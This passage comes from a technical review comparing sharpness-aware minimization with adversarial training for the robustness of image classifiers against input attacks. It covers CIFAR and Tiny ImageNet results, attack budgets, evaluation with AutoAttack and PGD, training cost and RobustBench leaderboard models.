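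Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, reached the opposite conclusion with a different measure, by which SAM does find flatter solutions. They added random noise to the weights, scaled to the largest weight in each filter, and measured how much *accuracy* fell. SAM networks tolerated this noise better than SGD networks, especially when the noise was small. Neither rescaling the weights nor a change in confidence alone can produce this result.

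Jacobson and colleagues found that training with random weight noise instead of SAM's gradient step raised a CIFAR-100 network's accuracy under strong weight noise from 56.2% to 71.0%, while clean accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 78.0%. They did not test attacks on the inputs. A useful control would be to attack networks trained with random noise and compare them with SAM networks that have the same tolerance to weight noise. If they resisted attacks as well as the SAM networks, flatness would be a much stronger candidate for the cause. If they didn't, the cause would more likely be SAM's particular choice of direction.

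To test fully whether flatness causes the robustness gain, researchers would train networks from matched seeds with SGD, SAM and random weight noise at several strengths, holding the weight norm fixed. They would keep only networks with nearly equal clean accuracy and multiply each network's scores by a constant to equalize average confidence, which changes no decisions. They could then check whether the remaining differences in sharpness predict accuracy under AutoAttack. A correlation could still come from a common cause, so the most informative run would be SAM with an added term that holds sharpness at SGD's level. If the robustness gain remained, flatness could not be its cause.

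## Stronger attacks and the gap to adversarial training

How much SAM improves robustness depends on how far the attacker may change each image. SAM helps most at around 1/255 in ℓ∞ and not at all at the usual test budget of 8/255, where models trained with adversarial training (AT) still classify most images correctly.

### Accuracy as the budget grows

Wei and colleagues ran the same ten-step ℓ∞ PGD attack on networks trained with SGD, SAM and AT. The AT networks in this table trained with a budget of 8/255. Accuracies are in per cent:

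| Training | CIFAR-10, 1/255 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-100, 1/255 | CIFAR-100, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 39.6 | 8.9 | 13.6 | 1.7 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 56.1 | 15.6 | 28.3 | 6.5 |
| AT, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 81.5 | 78.4 | 55.1 | 50.4 |

On CIFAR-10, doubling the budget removes 78% of the SGD network's remaining accuracy, 72% of the SAM network's and 4% of the AT network's. The SAM network is more accurate than the SGD network at the smaller budget, but its accuracy falls almost as steeply.

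SAM's gain can also be expressed as a smaller attack budget. Linear interpolation between the SGD network's clean accuracy and its accuracy at 1/255 suggests that it would match SAM's 56.1% at about 0.7/255. Training with SAM therefore gives roughly the same protection as reducing the attack budget by 0.3/255. The same calculation at 2/255 gives a reduction of about 0.2/255. Both figures are approximate because the true curve is not straight, but they are well below the smallest change that an 8-bit image can record.

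The best evidence for SAM alone at 8/255 comes from Crawford and colleagues. Under their 100-step PGD attack, accuracy was 0.6% for the SAM network, 0.7% for the SGD network and 61.6% for the adversarially trained network. Their attack was probably weaker than AutoAttack because it was targeted, so AutoAttack would be unlikely to give SAM a higher score.

AT also fails against large enough perturbations. The AT network's accuracy fell to 14.2% at 16/255 and 1.4% at 32/255. Interpolation between 1/255 and 3/255 suggests that the SGD network would fall to 14.2% at about 2.7/255 and the SAM network at about 2.8/255. Reducing accuracy to that level therefore takes a perturbation about six times as large with AT as with SGD, while SAM barely changes the size needed.

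### What AutoAttack removes from the PGD figures

PGD can miss adversarial examples, so some images that survive it may still fail under AutoAttack. Zhang and colleagues ran both attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 32/255. The table uses their results to calculate how much of each network's PGD accuracy disappears under AutoAttack, in per cent:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 33 | 41 |
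| SGD | 24 | 33 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 12 | 20 |
| AT, ℓ∞ 8/255 | less than 1 | 3 |
| AT, ℓ2 128/255 | 0 | 1 |

PGD overestimates the robustness of both networks, but it overestimates the SGD network's by more. Gradient masking in the SAM network would produce the opposite pattern. One possible reason is that the SAM network is less confident, which keeps its loss gradient further from zero and more useful to an attacker. Poorly chosen PGD step sizes may also explain part of the overestimates.

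The SAM network also passes one of Athalye and colleagues' checks for masking, since one-step FGSM was weaker against it than PGD. It appears to fail another, but this is weak evidence of masking. Pixle, which uses no gradients, reduced the network's CIFAR-10 accuracy to 14.3%, far below the 51.8% under AutoAttack. However, Pixle moves pixels around the image, which can change individual values by much more than the other attacks are allowed to. It also reduced the two AT networks' accuracy to 26.9% and 32.0%.

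Square Attack is a fairer test because it uses no gradients but has the same budget as the rest of AutoAttack. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) gives this as a reason to trust AutoAttack results. If Square Attack had broken many images that the gradient attacks missed, the SAM network's AutoAttack score would have fallen sharply.

AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. RobustBench lists one CIFAR-10 model with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 73.10% under an attack adapted to it. That model adds a feature-filtering operation to a trained network, and the adapted attack replaces the operation's gradient with an approximation. A SAM network has no such operation, so ordinary gradient attacks work on it without adaptation. Gradient masking is therefore unlikely to explain SAM's gain at 32/255 in ℓ2. The ℓ∞ results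 at 2/255 and above come only from PGD, so the true accuracies may be lower.

### Why adversarial training protects so much better

AT trains a network against nearly the same attack it later faces, but on training images instead of test images. For a batch of 128 CIFAR images, ten-step AT computes a separate perturbation of 3,072 values for each image and refines it ten times.

SAM takes one step to find one weight perturbation for the whole batch. Its radius ρ also has no fixed equivalent in ε, so a user can't choose protection against changes of 2/255, as they can with AT, and can only raise ρ and measure the resulting robustness.

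Wei and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to perturbation strength. They argue that both methods remove non-robust features, but that SAM perturbs them more gently and so keeps more clean accuracy. If strength were the main difference, a sufficiently gentle form of AT should give about the same clean and robust accuracy as SAM. But in their own CIFAR-10 results, AT with an ℓ2 budget of 16/255 almost matches SAM's clean accuracy and is far more robust.

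Increasing ρ does not look like an efficient way to close the gap either. On CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues found that raising ρ from 0.4 to 0.5 increased AutoAttack accuracy by 4.7 points and reduced clean accuracy by 0.9, or about five points gained for each point lost. Switching from SAM at ρ = 0.4 to AT at 16/255 gained 32.5 points and lost 4.4, a ratio of about seven to one. They did not test larger values of ρ, but two other results give reason to expect diminishing returns. Walter and colleagues' bound levels off however flat the loss becomes, and Crawford and colleagues found evidence that SAM leaves features fragile.

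### SAM as a substitute for adversarial training

Wei and colleagues propose SAM as a "lightweight substitute" for AT when the user cannot accept a loss of clean accuracy or a large increase in computation. Zhang and colleagues make a similar case for uses where accuracy has priority but some extra robustness is welcome. They describe AT's loss of clean accuracy as unacceptable in practice.

The paper's opening example supports this view. On CIFAR-100, SAM has 78.7% clean accuracy, compared with 58.3% for ℓ∞ AT and 64.2% for ℓ2 AT. But the AT networks were trained with budgets of 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 128/255 in ℓ2, while the test used 32/255 in ℓ2. The ℓ2 network therefore lost clean accuracy in exchange for protection against attacks four times as large as those in the test.

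AT with a smaller budget is a fairer comparison. The 2023 workshop paper has the results for both datasets, again under ten-step PGD:

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 1/255 | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 1/255 | CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 94.6 | 39.6 | 8.9 | 76.9 | 13.6 | 1.7 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 95.6 | 45.1 | 9.4 | 78.0 | 19.6 | 3.0 |
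| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7 | 56.1 | 15.6 | 78.7 | 28.3 | 6.5 |
| AT, ℓ2 16/255 | 94.5 | 82.2 | 61.7 | 74.8 | 52.8 | 31.4 |
| AT, ℓ2 32/255 | 93.7 | 84.9 | 70.9 | 73.2 | 57.4 | 40.6 |
| AT, ℓ∞ 1/255 | 93.7 | 86.4 | 75.5 | 73.1 | 60.4 | 46.6 |
| AT, ℓ∞ 2/255 | 92.8 | 87.4 | 79.6 | 70.1 | 60.3 | 50.6 |
| AT, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 90.9 | 86.4 | 81.3 | 66.2 | 59.3 | 52.0 |
| AT, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 84.2 | 81.5 | 78.4 | 60.4 | 55.1 | 50.4 |

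On CIFAR-10, AT at 16/255 is 26.1 points more accurate than SAM at ρ = 0.4 under the smaller attack and 46.1 points more accurate under the larger one. Its clean accuracy is only 0.2 points lower, which is within the variation between runs. SAM at ρ = 0.1 has a real advantage over AT of about one point in clean accuracy, but it is 37.1 points less accurate under the smaller attack.

The case for SAM is stronger on CIFAR-100, where AT at 16/255 has 3.9 points less clean accuracy than SAM at ρ = 0.4 and 2.1 points less than SGD. But AT raises accuracy at 1/255 from SAM's 28.3% to 52.8%. The gap in robust accuracy is even larger under AutoAttack with an ℓ2 budget of 32/255, where Zhang and colleagues measured 25.4% for SAM and 57.9% for AT, with clean accuracies of 78.7% and 74.3%.

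Large training budgets are a poor choice against small attacks. Against attacks of size 1/255, AT with a budget of 8/255 is less robust than AT with a budget of 1/255 on both datasets, and its clean accuracy is much lower. Against attacks of size 2/255, the most robust networks were trained with a budget of 4/255. Much of the clean accuracy that AT appears to lose in the opening example is therefore due to a training budget poorly matched to the attack.

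Which method is preferable depends on how often attacks occur. If a fraction q of inputs are adversarial, overall accuracy is

$$(1-q)\times\text{clean accuracy}+q\times\text{robust accuracy}$$

With the AutoAttack figures for CIFAR-100, SAM at ρ = 0.4 has higher overall accuracy than AT at 16/255 when fewer than about 12% of inputs are attacks. Compared with AT at 128/255, SAM is ahead up to about 31%. On CIFAR-10, using PGD at 1/255, even SAM at ρ = 0.1 loses its lead over AT at 16/255 once about 3% of inputs are attacks. This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. An attacker will usually aim for the more harmful ones, so AT becomes the better choice at lower attack rates than these.

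None of these papers makes the same comparison on Tiny ImageNet, the larger dataset, where Zhang and colleagues tested AT only at the large budgets. Their ℓ2 AT network had 41.6% clean accuracy and 32.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 57.9% and 10.3% for SAM. The CIFAR results suggest that a smaller budget would considerably reduce the 16.3-point gap in clean accuracy.

The comparison across architectures has a similar gap. On the wide convolutional network, SAM had 95.6% clean accuracy and 42.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, while AT had 87.2% and 79.7%. On the vision transformer, SAM had 69.4% and 24.2%, while AT had 62.2% and 51.9%. The AT clean accuracies again come from a single setting. For the smaller PreActResNet-18, the AT score of 81.4% differs from the 79.5% in the paper's main CIFAR-10 results, so the AT row may use a different attack budget from the SAM row.

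SAM matches small-budget AT against Pixle. On CIFAR-100, SAM's accuracy under this attack was 5.4% at ρ = 0.4 and 8.1% at ρ = 0.5, compared with 4.7% for AT at ℓ∞ 1/255 and 5.7% at ℓ2 16/255. SAM may therefore also protect against changes that AT did not train for, but all of these networks still misclassify more than 90% of attacked images.

### Training cost

Most of the cost of training comes from computing gradients. For each batch, ten-step AT computes ten to build the attack and one to update the weights. Wei and colleagues accordingly describe SAM as needing one time more computation than standard training, and AT ten times more. Two cheaper forms of AT cost about as much as SAM:

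| Training | Average gradient computations per batch |
|---|---|
| SGD | 1 |
| SAM | 2 |
| Single-step AT | 2 |
| SGD, then ten-step AT for the last 20 of 200 epochs | 2 |
| Seven-step AT | 8 |
| Ten-step AT | 11 |

Single-step AT replaces PGD with FGSM during training. Its main danger is catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist the one-step attack but loses all its robustness to stronger ones. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) tests several versions on CIFAR-10 with a WRN-28-10. N-FGSM adds random noise to each image before the step, and the paper's own ℓp-FGSM changes the norm that constrains the step instead. Robust accuracies are under AutoAttack, in per cent:

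| ℓ∞ budget | FGSM, clean | FGSM, robust | N-FGSM, clean | N-FGSM, robust | ℓp-FGSM, clean | ℓp-FGSM, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 90.8 | 74.7 | 89.3 | 73.1 | 89.0 | 76.1 |
| 4/255 | 87.9 | 61.6 | 86.3 | 59.8 | 85.7 | 62.1 |
| 8/255 | 84.9 | 0.0 | 74.7 | 41.7 | 79.8 | 42.4 |

Plain FGSM training collapses at 8/255 but works well at the small budgets where SAM is useful. Its robust accuracy of 74.7% at 2/255 is far above SAM's 15.6%, which was measured under ordinary PGD, a weaker attack. The comparison is approximate because the networks and training recipes differ, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap of 59 points. Its clean accuracy was about four points lower than SAM's. Low computation alone is therefore not a reason to choose SAM over adversarial training.

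Zhang and colleagues point out that the most efficient variants of SAM are faster than a well-known single-step AT method, but they did not measure those variants' robustness.

Applying AT only at the end of training is another way to save computation. Zhou and colleagues trained a network with SGD and switched to AT at epoch 180. Its error under attack fell sharply and soon matched that of a network trained with AT throughout, while its error on clean images rose slightly. They averaged the results over five runs. If training lasts 200 epochs and the attack takes ten steps, this schedule needs 180 + 20 × 11 = 400 epochs' worth of gradients, the same as SAM.

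They found a similar effect with SAM itself. A WideResNet-16-8 that switched from SGD to SAM for the last 25 of 200 epochs reached nearly the same test accuracy as one trained with SAM throughout, with only 1.125 times the computation of SGD. Using SAM only late in training also lowered the largest Hessian eigenvalue about as much as using it throughout. Starting with SAM and finishing with SGD gave little benefit, even when SAM covered 80% of training.

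Zhou and colleagues did not attack the networks that used SAM only late in training, so it is an open question whether these networks gain as much robustness as those that use SAM throughout. If they do, SAM's extra protection over SGD would require almost no extra computation. However, Zhou and colleagues used ρ = 0.05, and the largest robustness gains occur at much higher values.

### Weight perturbation inside adversarial training

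SAM and AT can also work together. Wu, Xia and Wang proposed adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) in 2020, which perturbs both the images and the weights:

$$\min_w\ \max_{v}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(w+v;\ x+\delta,\ y)\Big]$$

The weight change v has a limited size, usually set relative to the size of each layer's weights. In each update, AWP

1. runs an attack on the training images;
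2. shifts the weights in the direction that most increases the loss on the attacked images;
3. computes the gradient there and uses it to update the original weights.

SAM flattens the loss on clean images, while AWP flattens it on attacked ones. AWP's extra weight step adds about one gradient computation to the eleven that ten-step AT needs.

Zhang and colleagues compared AWP with ordinary AT on CIFAR-10, using AutoAttack with an ℓ2 budget of 32/255. With ℓ∞ training at 8/255, AWP raised robust accuracy from 79.5% to 80.1% but lowered clean accuracy from 84.5% to 82.0%. With ℓ2 training at 128/255, it raised robust accuracy from 84.8% to 86.3% and clean accuracy from 89.2% to 89.7%. AT has already removed most of the weaknesses that a small attack can exploit, so weight perturbation adds much less robustness to AT than to standard training, where SAM raised robust accuracy by 20 points.

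The benefit is clearer under larger attacks, where AT suffers from robust overfitting. Late in training, accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising while accuracy on attacked test images falls. In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) examined whether flatness prevents this. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs with many variants of AT, mostly with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The overfitting began shortly after epoch 60, when they first reduced the learning rate.

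Their measure of flatness is the average rise in loss on attacked images when the weights change at random:

$$\mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(w+v;x+\delta,y)\Big]-\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(w;x+\delta,y)$$

The random change v in each layer can be up to half the size of that layer's weights, and the attack runs again after every change. Scaling v by layer prevents a network from appearing flatter just because its weights are larger. The largest Hessian eigenvalue, by contrast, depends on the scale of the weights. In one adversarially trained network, rescaling the weights changed the eigenvalue from 1,990 to 505 or 7,936 without affecting robustness.

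The table gives their AutoAttack error rates at 8/255 as accuracies. Early stopping means using the network from the epoch with the highest robust accuracy on a small set of held-out images. Lower values in the last column mean a flatter loss.

| Training | Training images | Test images | Test images, early stopping | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 89.3 | 37.2 | 45.4 | 1.21 |
| AT with AWP | 56.9 | 45.7 | 46.4 | 0.35 |
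| AT with Entropy-SGD | 53.9 | 41.4 | 43.1 | 0.28 |
| AT with AutoAugment | 52.1 | 46.0 | 46.5 | 0.49 |
| AT with extra unlabelled images | 56.8 | 51.1 | 51.1 | 0.32 |

AWP raises robust accuracy by 8.5 points at the end of training, but by only one point when both networks use early stopping, so most of its benefit in this experiment comes from preventing robust overfitting. Standard training has no attacked images to overfit, so the gain from SAM must have another cause.

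Flatness alone is not enough either. Entropy-SGD, an optimizer designed to find flat minima, gave the flattest network in the table, but with early stopping that network was less robust than one trained with ordinary adversarial training. Training on extra unlabelled images helped robustness much more and gave a network about as flat.

Across all their networks, Stutz and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between the flatness of the adversarial loss and the loss on attacked test images. When they measured the flatness of the *clean* loss instead, the correlation was only 0.27. SAM flattens the clean loss, so their evidence for flatness concerns a different loss surface.

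The result does not rule out a role for flatness of the clean loss in SAM. All the networks were trained with adversarial training, and the attack budget was eight times the budget at which SAM helps most. Both correlations also use random weight changes, while SAM looks for the worst one. The worst-case sharpness of the clean loss increased during robust overfitting, and many of the more robust methods were fairly flat by that measure. But worst-case sharpness was also a weaker guide on attacked images, with a correlation of 0.54 with the loss.

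### The best results on RobustBench

The strongest adversarially trained networks have narrowed the gap in clean accuracy by using far more data and computation. RobustBench ranks a WideResNet-94-16 by Bartoldson and colleagues first on CIFAR-10, with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% under AutoAttack at 8/255. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed it first in June 2026. Its clean accuracy is only about one percentage point below that of the small SAM network at ρ = 0.4, but its training added 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times the number in the original training set.

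The best CIFAR-100 model on RobustBench, a WideResNet-70-16 trained with 50 million synthetic images, has 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy at 8/255. The small SAM network has 78.7% clean accuracy without extra data, so adversarial training still noticeably lowers clean accuracy on this dataset.

These comparisons understate how much clean accuracy AT loses, because a standard network with the same size and training data as the AT network would probably be more accurate than the small SAM network. *VanillaBench* partly addresses this by comparing each robust model with the best standard classifier published by the same year. This accounts for general progress in image classification, but the two models can still differ in architecture and training data. Measuring the loss from AT at this scale would require training the same large network on the same synthetic images with SGD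 and SAM.
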